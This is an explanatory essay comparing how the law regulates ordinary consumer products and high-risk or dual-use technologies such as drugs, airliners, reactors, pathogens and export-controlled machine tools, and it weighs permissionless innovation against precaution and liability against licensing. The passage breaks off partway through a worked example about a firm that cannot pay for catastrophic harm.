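# Why dual-use and catastrophic-risk technologies are regulated more tightly than ordinary consumer products

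## How ordinary products and dangerous technologies are regulated

Safety regulation is the law that controls who may make, sell and use a product or technology, and on what conditions. It comes in two main forms. Companies can sell most goods without prior approval, but if the goods turn out to hurt people, officials arrange a recall, courts award damages, and firms that broke a rule pay a penalty. Lawyers call this *ex post* control because it comes after the harm. A smaller group of technologies, including medicines, aircraft, nuclear reactors, dangerous microbes and goods with military uses, is subject to *ex ante* control, which means that people need a licence or other official approval before they go ahead. Regulation counts as tight when people need permission, proof of safety or continuous supervision before or while they use a technology.

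A toaster manufacturer and a reactor builder therefore live under very different laws. Before asking why, we can see how the laws differ by following six items from invention to use: a toaster, a prescription drug, an airliner, a power reactor, a listed pathogen and a machine tool under export control. The main example is American law, and the second is the European Union's product rules.

### The toaster

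A company can sell a new toaster in the United States without anyone's prior approval. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency responsible for such products, gives no pre-market approvals and does not license manufacturers, importers or resellers, according to its *Online Sellers Safety Guide FAQs*. It also seldom writes the safety standards. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* explains that since 1981 Congress has generally required the agency to defer to voluntary standards, most of them drafted by industry bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories. To impose a mandatory rule, the agency must show that the rule is reasonably necessary, that its benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that nothing less burdensome would work. Any affected company can then challenge the rule in a federal appeals court. Between 1972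 and 2018, the agency issued about 40 mandatory rules and bans while overseeing roughly 10,000 types of product.

The burden of proof thus rests largely on the state, both before and after a product is sold. Whoever bears that burden must produce the evidence and loses if it isn't good enough. A firm that learns of a substantial hazard must report it immediately, but the agency can generally order a recall only after a hearing, so in practice it negotiates recalls with firms. In July 2026, Panasonic recalled about 11,480 toaster ovens with poorly insulated power cords and offered full refunds (CPSC, *Panasonic Recalls Electric Toaster Ovens Due to Shock and Fire Hazards*, 2026). Customers had sent in five reports, four of them about tripped breakers or outlets, and nobody had been hurt.

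Ex post regulation does not always work that well. A year after Toastmaster first recalled a model whose heating elements could stay on, owners had returned only seven per cent of 8,857 toasters, according to CPSC's *Low Return Rate Prompts Second Notice* (1991). A recall works only if the products can be found. Civil and criminal penalties and private lawsuits back up recalls, and a maker can be sued even over a toaster that met every federal rule.

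European firms must do more before selling a product. Under the European Union's general law on consumer goods, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), firms may sell only safe products. A manufacturer must analyse the risks and draw up a technical file before the first sale, but no official reads the file before then. For mains-voltage appliances, *Directive 2014/35/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) leaves the whole safety assessment to the manufacturer, on the grounds that the manufacturer knows the design best. American law on children's products goes further by generally requiring test results from an accredited outside laboratory, but the maker still issues the certificate and the CPSC does not approve the product.

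### The drug and the airliner

A company with a new drug, by contrast, needs clearance even to test it on people. It files its plans with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and waits 30 days, during which the agency can halt the trial. The company must then apply for approval to sell the drug. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* bars anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce without an approval in force. The applicant must submit full reports of its studies of safety and effectiveness, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The FDA then has 180 days, or longer if the applicant agrees, to approve the drug or offer a hearing.

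In *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration*, reproduced by OpenJurist, a federal appeals court wrote that the "burden is on the sponsor of the drug". Under the current rule, *Refusal to approve an NDA* in the eCFR, the FDA can refuse a new drug application (NDA) because there is too little information to tell whether the drug is safe, without finding that it is dangerous. The agency can also refuse if there isn't substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that the drug works. A toaster company, by contrast, does not have to prove to an official that its product works.

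The burden of showing that a drug is safe stays with the company after approval. Under the 1938 drug act, *P.L. 75–717*, one ground for withdrawing an approval is new evidence that a drug "is not shown to be safe". Patients can also sue.

The maker of an airliner needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at several stages. The U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* (2019) provides for a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for making copies of it, and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft, which the FAA issues after inspection. The applicant for a type certificate must show that the design meets the standards in force, as eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations* provides. The FAA can also require any tests it considers necessary for safety.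 The statute lets the agency rely on certifications from design and production organisations that it has examined.

An applicant who meets the standards is entitled to the certificate, and the FAA cannot refuse it on the grounds that there are already enough airliners. After a crash, the independent National Transportation Safety Board investigates, and the FAA can order repairs or ground a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people.

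### The reactor, the pathogen and the machine tool

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nobody may build or run a nuclear power reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and each licence covers a particular plant on a particular site. The older route requires a construction permit and then an operating licence, while a newer one combines them. Either way, the applicant submits a safety analysis covering the design, the site, possible accidents and emergency plans, and the Commission must find that the plant will give the public adequate protection. It must also refuse a licence that it judges "inimical to the common defense and security", a ground that has no counterpart in the law on ordinary consumer products. An executive order of May 2025 told the Commission to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months.

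The initial licence lasts up to 40 years. The people at the controls need their own licences, and the Commission inspects the plant throughout and can order it to shut down. If an accident happens, a special scheme under the Price-Anderson Act handles much of the compensation that would be left to ordinary lawsuits in the case of appliances.

The bacterium that causes anthrax occurs in nature, although laboratories can and do alter microbes. American law therefore controls possession of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, whether or not anyone intends to sell them. A laboratory that wants to keep the anthrax bacterium, *Bacillus anthracis*, must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run together. It must also show that its containment, security and emergency plans are adequate. Everyone with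 access must pass an FBI background check, which some people, such as those with serious criminal convictions, cannot pass.

Registration lasts at most three years, transfers to another laboratory need prior approval, and the laboratory must report any theft, loss or release immediately. An exception covers hospital laboratories that find a listed organism in a patient's sample, but they must normally destroy it or transfer it to a registered holder within seven days of identifying it. Unregistered possession is a federal crime even if it has caused no release or illness.

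A computer-controlled milling machine that cuts metal along five axes is ordinary factory equipment, and an American firm may generally sell it to another American firm as freely as a consumer product. But the United States controls exports of such machines because they also make weapon parts. In his preface to Harris's *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (2016), Robert Rosner lists high-precision manufacturing tools among the first objects of concern when fears of nuclear proliferation arose early in the Cold War.

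The exporter checks the machine against the Department of Commerce's Commerce Control List, which describes machine tools by features such as number of axes and accuracy. Whether the firm needs a licence depends on the machine, the country, the buyer and the intended use. Officials presume approval for some destinations and denial for others. They may refuse a licence on grounds of national security or foreign policy, however well the machine is built. A firm that ships without a required licence risks prosecution and the loss of its right to export.

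Governments coordinate many of these controls. Kanetake's *Balancing Innovation, Development, and Security* traces the lists of controlled goods to arrangements among supplier states, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which was formed after India's 1974 nuclear test. The controls can also apply to scientific manuscripts. In 2012 the Dutch government required researchers to get an export licence before sending an American journal manuscripts describing strains of H5N1 bird flu that spread easily between mammals. The lead researcher challenged the requirement in court. A district court upheld it in 2013, but an appeals court annulled that judgment in 2015 because he had suffered no damage and so had no case to bring.

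| Item | Permission needed first? | Who must prove what | Can the state refuse? | What follows an accident or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | No | Maker has a duty to sell safe goods; regulator must justify a mandatory rule or a forced recall | No, but it can ban or recall later | Hazard report, recall, penalties, lawsuits |
| Prescription drug | Yes, for human trials and for sale | Company must show safety and effectiveness | Yes, even for lack of information | New warnings, withdrawal of approval, lawsuits |
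| Airliner | Yes, for the design, its production and each aircraft | Applicant must show that it meets the standards | Yes, if it falls short of them | Independent investigation, compulsory repairs, grounding, lawsuits |
| Power reactor | Yes, to build and to run | Applicant must show adequate protection of the public | Yes, on safety or security grounds | Shutdown orders, licence changes, special compensation scheme |
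| Listed pathogen | Yes, for the laboratory, each person and each transfer | Laboratory must show containment and security; staff must pass checks | Yes | Immediate report, suspension, prosecution |
| Machine tool | Not at home; yes for controlled exports | Exporter must disclose the item, buyer and use | Yes, on security or foreign-policy grounds | Prosecution, fines, loss of export rights |

### Hazard, risk and catastrophe

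A hazard is anything with the potential to do harm, such as a live wire, a reactor core or a vial of spores. The European Union's general product regulation defines risk as the combination of the probability of a hazard causing harm and the severity of that harm. A well-contained reactor may therefore be a small risk even though it is a very large hazard.

A catastrophe is a harm so large that society could not compensate for it or readily recover from it. Average harm can hide the risk of one. Suppose one technology has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing ten people, and another has a one-in-ten-million chance each year of killing 100,000. Both have an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year, but only the second could cause anything like a catastrophe.

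### Accident and misuse

Harm can also be either accidental or intended. Accidents happen when a part fails or a person makes a mistake, while misuse is deliberate and can cause damage even when the technology works perfectly. Consumer law deals mostly with accidents. The European Union's directive on electrical equipment requires appliances to be safe only under conditions of use that result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", so the maker does not have to design against arson. However, the general product regulation does count protection against malicious hackers as part of safety where the product requires it.

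An export licence for a machine tool, by contrast, is meant to prevent misuse and has nothing to do with whether the machine might injure its operator. Reactors and pathogens raise concerns about both accidents and misuse, so a laboratory needs good air filters as well as a lock and a list of vetted staff. Engineers can test an aircraft wing until it breaks, but no test of a milling machine will reveal what the buyer intends to do with it. Regulators concerned about misuse therefore look at people and destinations. The term "dual-use" describes technology with both legitimate and seriously harmful uses, and it appears mainly in the law on misuse.

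### Two ways for a regulator to be wrong

An official can err by approving something harmful or by blocking something good. Delaying something good is partly the same error as blocking it, because everyone who would have benefited goes without it in the meantime. Most of them never learn of the delay, while people harmed by a bad approval can be identified and can sue.

The 737 MAX shows how hard it can be to tell approving an unsafe product from delaying a safe one. The FAA plainly made the first error when it certified the model that later crashed twice. In October 2026, after years of delays, it certified a larger version, the MAX 10 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Customers had 1,555 of them on order, according to Boeing figures cited in Airways' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 After Years of Delays*. If the aircraft was fit to fly years ago, some of that wait was the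 second error. But the approval also triggered new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet, which suggests that the time was not all wasted.

Export officials face the same problem with less information. In January 2012, Britain licensed a shipment of sodium fluoride to Syria. The chemical is used in toothpaste and drinking water, but it can also be used to make the nerve agent sarin. Officials had found no grounds for refusal. After a sarin attack on civilians near Damascus in August 2013, the British press criticised the licence, although Kanetake notes that no credible evidence links the exported chemicals to the attack. Refusing every such licence would have avoided the embarrassment but also blocked a lot of trade for ordinary uses such as toothpaste.

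Officials can make these errors under either form of control, but the burden of proof determines which error they make by default when evidence is thin. If little is known about a product's safety, a toaster stays on sale, while a drug is kept off the market. Such doubtful cases are common when a technology is new.

### A scale of strictness

These six regimes are better described as points on a scale than as two groups. At the loose end, makers check their own products. Next, in order of strictness, come outside testing, as with children's goods, official approval of a design, official inspection of each unit, a licence for each site with lifelong supervision, and control over who may possess the item at all. European product law includes a similar scale. The European Union's directive on electrical equipment refers to a common set of assessment procedures that range from the least to the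 most stringent, in proportion to the risk. Machine tools fit the scale less neatly because they can be sold freely to some buyers but are tightly controlled for others, so strictness depends on the buyer as well as the product.

Catastrophic risk is one reason to regulate a technology strictly, but it cannot be the only one. It explains the strict control of nuclear reactors and some pathogens, but not of drugs and airliners, which also need approval before they enter service. A bad drug harms the people who take it, sometimes thousands of them, and a plane crash may kill several hundred. These events are terrible, but society recovers from them.

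Total harm doesn't explain the pattern either. The CPSC estimates that deaths, injuries and property damage from consumer product incidents cost the United States more than $1 trillion a year, yet it approves none of those products in advance. The figure is a rough guide to danger, because it includes incidents in which nothing was wrong with the product. Cars kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, but carmakers certify their own vehicles for the US market, while the European Union requires official approval before a new model is sold.

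Buyers' inability to judge a pill or an aircraft wing by looking at it may also help explain why these products need approval before sale, but Congress said much the same about household goods. CPSC's *Consumer Product Safety Act* (2011), a staff compilation of the statute, includes the finding that complex products often leave users unable to anticipate risks and protect themselves. Congress concluded that such goods needed a regulator, but still allowed them to be sold without prior approval.

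## The presumption of free innovation

Congress's treatment of household goods fits a wider default. In the United States, as in most market economies, people may make and sell new things unless someone shows a good reason to stop them. The best-known modern defender of this default, which he calls permissionless innovation, is Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has worked at several free-market think tanks. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) argues that "experimentation with new technologies and business models should generally be permitted by default" and that society can deal with problems if they develop. He thinks anyone who wants to block an invention beforehand should have to make a compelling case that it will do serious harm.

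The position rests on four premises: new technology brings large benefits that are hard to foresee, regulators know too little to choose among inventions, people can correct most harms after they appear, and anyone who restricts another person's liberty must justify doing so. Thierer applies the position to internet-connected household devices, among other things, so a Wi-Fi toaster oven is a fair test case.

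### Four premises and a toaster oven

Thierer's main evidence about benefits is the internet, which was closed to commerce until the early 1990s. In 1982 a handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending email for profit over ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, was "both anti-social and illegal". Thierer thinks the people behind such rules meant well but couldn't imagine what a commercial network would bring. Nobody noticed the loss while the ban lasted, because people don't miss services, such as search engines, that don't exist yet. He borrows the point from Frédéric Bastiat, a nineteenth-century French economist who contrasted the visible effects of a policy with its unseen ones.

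In Communications of the ACM's *Counterpoint*, Thierer and a co-author make a similar argument about delay. They cite a model in which regulation that delays driverless cars by 5 per cent leads to 15,500 additional deaths, and a 25 per cent delay leads to 112,400. These estimates depend on the cars being much safer than human drivers, which a regulator would want the maker to show.

One model of connected oven might make breakfast only slightly easier, so the premise has to be about connected devices as a class. Thierer quotes a consultancy's forecast that their economic impact in 2025 would be $3.9 trillion to $11.1 trillion a year, and no official could sensibly weigh a single oven against a range like that. But harms are hard to foresee too, so the argument also needs the claim that benefits usually outweigh them. Thierer says they "almost always" do, and he is very probably right about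 kitchen appliances.

The claim about regulators' knowledge goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, whose *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) supplies the epigraph to Thierer's book. In a 1945 essay, "The Use of Knowledge in Society", Hayek argued that the facts an economic planner would need are scattered among millions of people, many of them local and fleeting, and that no central office could gather them. Prices and competition put this knowledge to use without anyone collecting it. By the same reasoning, an official can't tell which new kitchen gadgets people will want or how they will use them.

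That is a strong argument against letting officials pick winners, but a weaker one against safety rules. An official can know that a badly insulated cord can give someone a shock without knowing whether the toaster oven will sell. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted that banning certain poisons, or requiring special precautions in their use, was compatible with a competitive economy. Thierer also replies that rules written in advance miss problems nobody expected, as well as forbidding things that would have done no harm. For example, a standard for cords would not have prevented an oven from leaking its owner's Wi-Fi password.

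Some harms from an appliance are easier to correct than others. The maker can fix faulty software overnight with an update. A bad cord is harder to fix because owners must hear of the recall and act on it, and most owners of Toastmaster's defective toasters had not done so a year later. Stolen personal data can't be taken back. Still, each failure is small and mostly affects one household, and the maker can improve the next model. Thierer quotes the writer Virginia Postrel, who described mistakes as "the correctable by-products of experimentation", and this describes an oven's failures well.

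The premise about liberty is moral, so it would hold even if the benefits were smaller than Thierer expects. American product law is largely consistent with it, since the consumer safety agency has to justify a mandatory rule. The premise is strongest where buyers risk only themselves. Thierer complains, for instance, that in 2013 the Food and Drug Administration ordered 23andMe to stop marketing health information with its $99 home genetic test. But a duty to justify restrictions leaves open what counts as a good enough justification, and a serious danger to other people is an obvious candidate.

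### Wildavsky on trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safe by taking risks. Most defenders of free innovation accept that it reduces safety somewhat and argue that progress is worth it, but Wildavsky denied that there was such a trade-off.

Wildavsky began by distinguishing anticipation, which means trying to prevent a hypothesised danger, from resilience, which means coping with dangers once they have appeared and learning from them. In *Anticipation versus Resilience*, he gave an example from medicine, where forbidding the sale of certain drugs is anticipation and an industry able to invent new drugs for new diseases is a source of resilience.

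Advocates of resilience argue that nobody can be sure what a new thing will do, and that the same object usually brings both safety and harm, as a drug does. A regulator who blocks it to avoid the harm also gives up the safety, and older dangers that it might have reduced continue. Wildavsky called the demand for a guarantee beforehand "trial without error", and thought that anyone who took it seriously could never do anything. His "rule of sacrifice" held that a system stays stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. Individual firms and products fail, and everybody else learns from it. Advocates also argued that wealth makes people safer, because richer people can buy better food, housing and medical care. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, a sympathetic summary from an advocacy group, concludes that a safety rule must save more people than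 it kills by making people poorer.

Wildavsky accepted anticipation in some cases. In the review essay *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, the American sociologist Short (1990) writes that Wildavsky preferred it when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. If either condition fails, he wanted more resilience and less anticipation. Insulation on a toaster cord easily meets both conditions, so even Wildavsky's theory leaves room for a fair number of ordinary safety standards.

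Short thought the general argument went too far. Wildavsky had reasoned that since life keeps getting safer while new hazards keep arriving, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. But many of those "new" hazards were existing ones that scientists had newly discovered. Short also credited part of the gain in health to public monitoring that governments might never have set up if they had followed Wildavsky's preferences. He further objected that Wildavsky counted total benefits and harms but paid little attention to who received which, even though people harmed by someone else's error may take little comfort in what society learned from it.

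The theory was tested before the book appeared, when the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania suffered a partial meltdown on 28 March 1979. Four days later, in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, Wildavsky (1979) asked whether the accident had refuted his thesis that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all. "I think not," he answered, arguing that accidents show only that risk is part of life. That is a fair reply to anyone who had believed reactors could never fail, but it leaves open how large an error a society can tolerate in order to learn from it.

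### From theory to policy

In 1997 the Clinton White House adopted the presumption for internet commerce. *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* called on governments to take "a non-regulatory, market-oriented approach" and to let private companies lead. Part of the reasoning was Hayek's knowledge problem, made worse by business models that changed so fast that rules were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted". Congress had already passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996, which shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Thierer credits these decisions with much of America's lead in digital technology and wants to extend the same default to physical products.

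Others have defended the same default under different names. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2019), a Washington think tank, opposes the precautionary principle, which favours protective action before science has established a harm. It proposes an "innovation principle" instead, arguing that governments should encourage innovations because most are beneficial and pose little risk. The philosopher Max More proposes a "proactionary principle", under which policymakers should protect the freedom to innovate while planning for side effects.

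All of these writers want markets to be governed by some law. Under the Clinton framework, governments would still prevent fraud, protect consumers and enforce contracts. The framework also addressed encryption, a dual-use technology that scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Encryption protects trade secrets but also hides criminals' messages, and the framework called it "a double-edged sword". The administration loosened export controls on encryption but did not abolish them, so one of the internet's basic tools remained under a form of prior permission even while the government was freeing the internet.

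In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Thierer writes that his approach is "not synonymous with anarchy" and lists the remedies that remain: lawsuits over injuries, class actions, contract law, recalls and consumer protection. If an internet-connected oven sets fire to a kitchen, the owner can sue the maker for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The owner may also be able to recover damages for a defect under product liability law without proving the maker was careless.

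Some defenders of the presumption, however, want to weaken those remedies. Wildavsky complained that courts had moved from negligence towards strict liability, under which a defendant pays even without fault, and that firms frightened of lawsuits were withholding useful products. Thierer and his co-author want to "retain and expand" the immunity of online intermediaries for what third parties do with their services. Both positions have some merit, but society can deal with harm later only if there is an effective remedy, so the case for not requiring a licence weakens as lawsuits become harder to win.

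### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change while it is young, but people can't yet tell what it will do. Once they can see its effects, businesses and daily habits have grown up around it and change "has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming". For example, a government in 1900 could have shaped the development of the car in almost any way, but nobody knew that cars would lead to suburbs and smog. By 1960 these effects were clear, but whole cities depended on cars.

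Those who favour early control conclude that waiting means losing the chance to control a technology. The bioethicist Wendell Wallach, for example, prefers "upstream" management to rules that arrive once a technology is entrenched. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), Thierer complains that Wallach and similar writers rarely say what the early rules should be. Thierer expects people to adapt and "muddle through", as they have before.

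The dilemma also gives him some support. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article about how to escape it, explains that early knowledge is poor because young technologies are still changing and their effects become evident only as people build, use and scale them. A rule written before then is partly a guess. If people learn about a technology mainly by using it, a ban on use also prevents most of that learning.

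Collingridge's dilemma can't settle the argument because it leaves open whether acting too early or too late is the worse mistake. That depends on how hard a technology becomes to change once it is widely used, and on how much damage it could do in the meantime. With the connected oven, officials lose little by waiting. Collingridge advised worrying less about forecasting and more about keeping technologies easy to change, so that a society could correct its mistakes when it found them. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) similarly recommend that governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building up their ability to act.

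### How wide is the exception?

No prominent figure in this debate supports the unrestricted sale of bomb-grade uranium. Thierer himself names uranium and bazookas as things governments rightly restrict. He would accept "at least a light version" of precaution where an innovation threatens "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic harm", and he adds in a table in the book that the harm should be highly probable. In his view, harms that are improbable, psychological, distant, reversible or trivial generally don't justify precaution.

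Thierer's later wording varies. In the 2022 essay, on when the most extreme controls are justified, he listed the same five features but added a sixth with "or", a direct threat to "life and limb". In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* (2025), he dropped the sixth and joined the other five with "and". If a harm must have every one of these features, the exception excludes a reactor meltdown, because a meltdown at any given plant is very unlikely. If one feature is enough, the exception covers cars, ladders and gas stoves, all of which threaten life and limb. Thierer presumably wants officials to weigh the features together, which is reasonable, but then the list doesn't settle hard cases.

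The probability of harm also depends on whether it is assessed for one user or for all users together. Any particular buyer of enriched uranium is unlikely to make a bomb, but if anyone could buy it, the chance that somebody would make one is not small. Thierer seems to consider all users together when he defends controls on autonomous weapons, since he refers to the consequences of "unrestricted use". Someone who assesses one user or one plant at a time will find far fewer exceptions to the presumption of free innovation.

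People who agree that nuclear power should be an exception to the presumption of free innovation can still disagree about how strictly to regulate it. Thierer accepts that nuclear and chemical technologies need some limits even in civilian use, because they "can pose grave danger if misused". He also says that excessive precaution has regulated nuclear power "out of existence". These views are consistent, since a person can support licensing reactors and still think the licences are far too hard to get.

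In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky's conditions for anticipation were mostly about knowledge. People had to know what would go wrong, when it would happen, and how and how much to respond. But a decade earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had imagined a situation so precarious that "the slightest error" could spread through the system and cause a catastrophe. They wrote that people in that situation would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. A danger that is both ruinous and poorly understood calls for anticipation by this earlier standard, even though it doesn't meet the later conditions about knowledge. Many of the technologies that governments regulate most tightly posed such a danger when they were new.

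Thierer also places the burden of proving an exception on critics, who can't merely hypothesise a risk but "need to prove it", using methods that weigh costs against benefits. That is a sensible demand for products such as toasters, which have injury records, but for a technology with no record, there may be no odds to calculate. Whoever bears the burden will then nearly always lose, whether critics must show that a catastrophe is highly probable before the technology is built or developers must show that it is impossible. The law has no settled way to choose between these burdens. *Between Permission and Protection* (Larouche and Yu, 2025) finds that permissive and protective approaches developed side by side as governments regulated different sectors, without any sound theory of how law and innovation are related.

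### The charge that it is a political weapon

Gilad Rosner, a privacy researcher, and Vian Bakir of Bangor University object to how people use the presumption in politics. Rosner and Bakir (2021), in *Governing Philosophies in Technology Policy*, examined how the ideas of permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle developed. A summary of their work, the Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, accuses some British and American policymakers of "hijacking language" to make precaution look like hatred of machines, in order to serve a libertarian agenda. Rosner and Bakir say the choice between innovation and regulation is false. They point to the European Union's draft AI rules of 2021, which would have banned a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and left many others to voluntary codes of conduct.

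Critics can point to Thierer's own writing. He attributes his opponents' views to a "stasis mentality", nostalgia and "Chicken Little–ism". He also says the precautionary principle requires developers to prove that an invention will cause no harm at all, which is more than American law requires even of a reactor builder. In September 2026 he and Nicholas Thielman attacked a bill to ban artificial superintelligence in an article titled *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (R Street Institute, 2026).

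Thierer had answered much of the charge in advance. He wrote in 2016 that permissionless innovation is "not an absolutist position" and that its purpose is not to protect corporate profits. He also acknowledges many hybrid approaches between the two principles. He counters that established firms often like strict rules because newcomers can't afford to comply, and he repeats the complaint that AI companies want regulation as a "moat" against competitors. Rosner and Bakir may be right about the rhetoric and Thierer about the moat, but neither point shows whether the four premises hold for a particular technology.

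American politicians have not treated the presumption as fixed. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, as quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". By May 2026 some of the administration's officials wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug", according to the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026). After the November elections, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expected the incoming Congress to push for heavy AI regulation, which the president, who still favoured a light touch, could veto.

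## Harm to outsiders and the limits of lawsuits

The first reason to regulate some technologies more tightly than others is that they can harm people who did not buy them. A faulty toaster oven usually harms the household that bought it, but a reactor or an anthrax laboratory puts its neighbors at risk. They can escape that risk only by moving, and they may not know about it. This argument has an economic version and a moral one.

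### Externality and consent

Buyers often trade safety for other things. An article from the Cato Institute points out that people don't always buy the safest ladder, and that they drive small cars when they could drive tanks. Someone who picks the cheaper ladder keeps the savings and bears the risk of falling. The seller also has a reason to care about safety, because customers who hear about falls will shop elsewhere. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews the economics of accidents and concludes that liability matters less when the victims are customers, since the market already gives sellers some incentive to prevent harm. (Trout works for a company that insures AI.) People who live near a reactor often aren't its customers, so they can't put pressure on its operator by taking their business elsewhere.

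Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people other than the buyer and seller. If a reactor's owner doesn't have to bear its neighbours' expected losses, nuclear electricity looks cheaper than it is, and the owner will build too much and spend too little on safety. Damages, a tax or a safety rule can make the owner take those losses into account. Some risk will remain, which economists accept if removing it would cost more than the benefit is worth.

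The moral argument is that nobody should have to bear a serious risk for someone else's benefit without agreeing to it. The common law used to make a similar distinction. According to Reason's *Courting Danger* (1989), contract law governed consensual dealings, and tort law, the law of civil wrongs, governed "uninvited encounters".

Suppose a plant's benefits exceed its expected harm and its owner could pay every claim in full. The economic objection to the plant disappears, but the objection about consent remains, because the neighbours never agreed to the risk and compensation after a cancer diagnosis is a poor substitute for having been asked. Consent can also be a problem when no outsider is harmed. A patient who takes a pill without knowing its side effects creates no externality, but the patient's consent means little. Concern about consent can therefore help explain why drugs and airliners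 need approval, which concern about outsiders mostly can't.

A strict requirement that people consent to the risks others impose on them would forbid nearly everything, even driving, which endangers strangers. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued that drivers have little complaint against one another because they impose roughly equal risks. But someone who imposes far more risk than he receives owes his victims compensation, even if he was careful. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, applies this principle to AI disasters. It fits nuclear reactors at least as well, because a reactor's neighbours do nothing that puts its owner in comparable danger.

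A utility also can't practically negotiate with 100,000 neighbours one by one, and any of them could hold out for more money. A public licence replaces those negotiations by letting officials who answer to an elected government decide on everyone's behalf. It is an imperfect substitute because people far from the plant may outvote those nearest it, and people downwind in another country have no vote.

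So the moral version leads fairly directly to requiring public permission. Whether the economic version supports licensing depends on how well lawsuits work, because a lawsuit can also make an owner pay for harm.

### Shavell's four conditions

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the standard way to choose between liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He named four factors: whether officials or private parties know more about the risk, whether the party that does harm can pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

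Firms tend to understand their own machines, and the price of making them safer, better than officials do, which usually favours liability over regulation. Liability also usually costs less to administer. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, observes that courts examine a firm's behaviour only after harm occurs, whereas inspectors have to check every firm. But the case for regulation is stronger when a firm can't pay for the harm it causes or its victims are unlikely to sue, because the firm then escapes part of the cost of its actions.

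For a toaster, all four conditions favour liability. The maker knows the design best. The worst likely outcome is a house fire, which a solvent or insured manufacturer can pay for. The victim generally knows who made the toaster and can sue soon afterwards. Approving every model of every appliance in advance would be expensive. Liability works less well for small harms, because hardly anybody hires a lawyer over them, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission can deal with those through recalls.

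Drugs are a mixed case. The company knows the drug's chemistry, but nobody knows the rarer side effects before large trials, and a company that relies on its reputation might prefer not to look for them. Large drug companies can pay most claims, but patients have trouble bringing them. A patient who has a heart attack can't usually tell whether a pill caused it, and some harms take decades to appear. American doctors gave pregnant women the synthetic hormone DES from the 1940s until 1971, when researchers linked it to a rare cancer in their daughters. Many of the daughters couldn't find out which of the many manufacturers had made their mothers' pills. The Food and Drug Administration had allowed DES to be sold, so regulation did no better at first, but the agency could have demanded better studies without waiting for someone to sue.

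For a nuclear reactor, the operator's knowledge of its own plant is the only factor that favours liability over regulation. It does so only slightly, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sees every plant and can apply what it learns at one to the rest. Few utilities could pay for the damage from a major accident. Radiation victims may fall ill years later with cancers that are common anyway, so they would struggle to prove that the accident was the cause. The United States has fewer than a hundred operating power reactors, so inspecting them all is cheap compared with what an accident could cost. A pathogen laboratory is in a similar position, though it may have even less money, and an outbreak can be very hard to trace to its source.

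In the working-paper version of *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) suggests leaving typical torts mainly to liability and directly constraining activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. Shavell thought the law broadly followed this pattern. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) finds that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators don't know enough and firms don't always pay for the harm they cause. That helps explain why drug companies need approval and can still be sued.

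Courts could try to do the regulators' job, and some have set up institutions to administer their judgments in toxic-substance cases. A chapter in the National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) advises against courts taking on this role, on the grounds that they "are not very good at acting like agencies".

### A firm that can't pay

For catastrophes, the most important of Shavell's conditions is the ability to pay. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if its assets are too small to cover the harm it may cause. Such a party can lose no more than its assets, however much a court orders it to pay.

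Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs a plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. The firm could halve the risk for $100 million a year. That would save society $500 million a year in expected harm, five times the cost, so the firm should do it.

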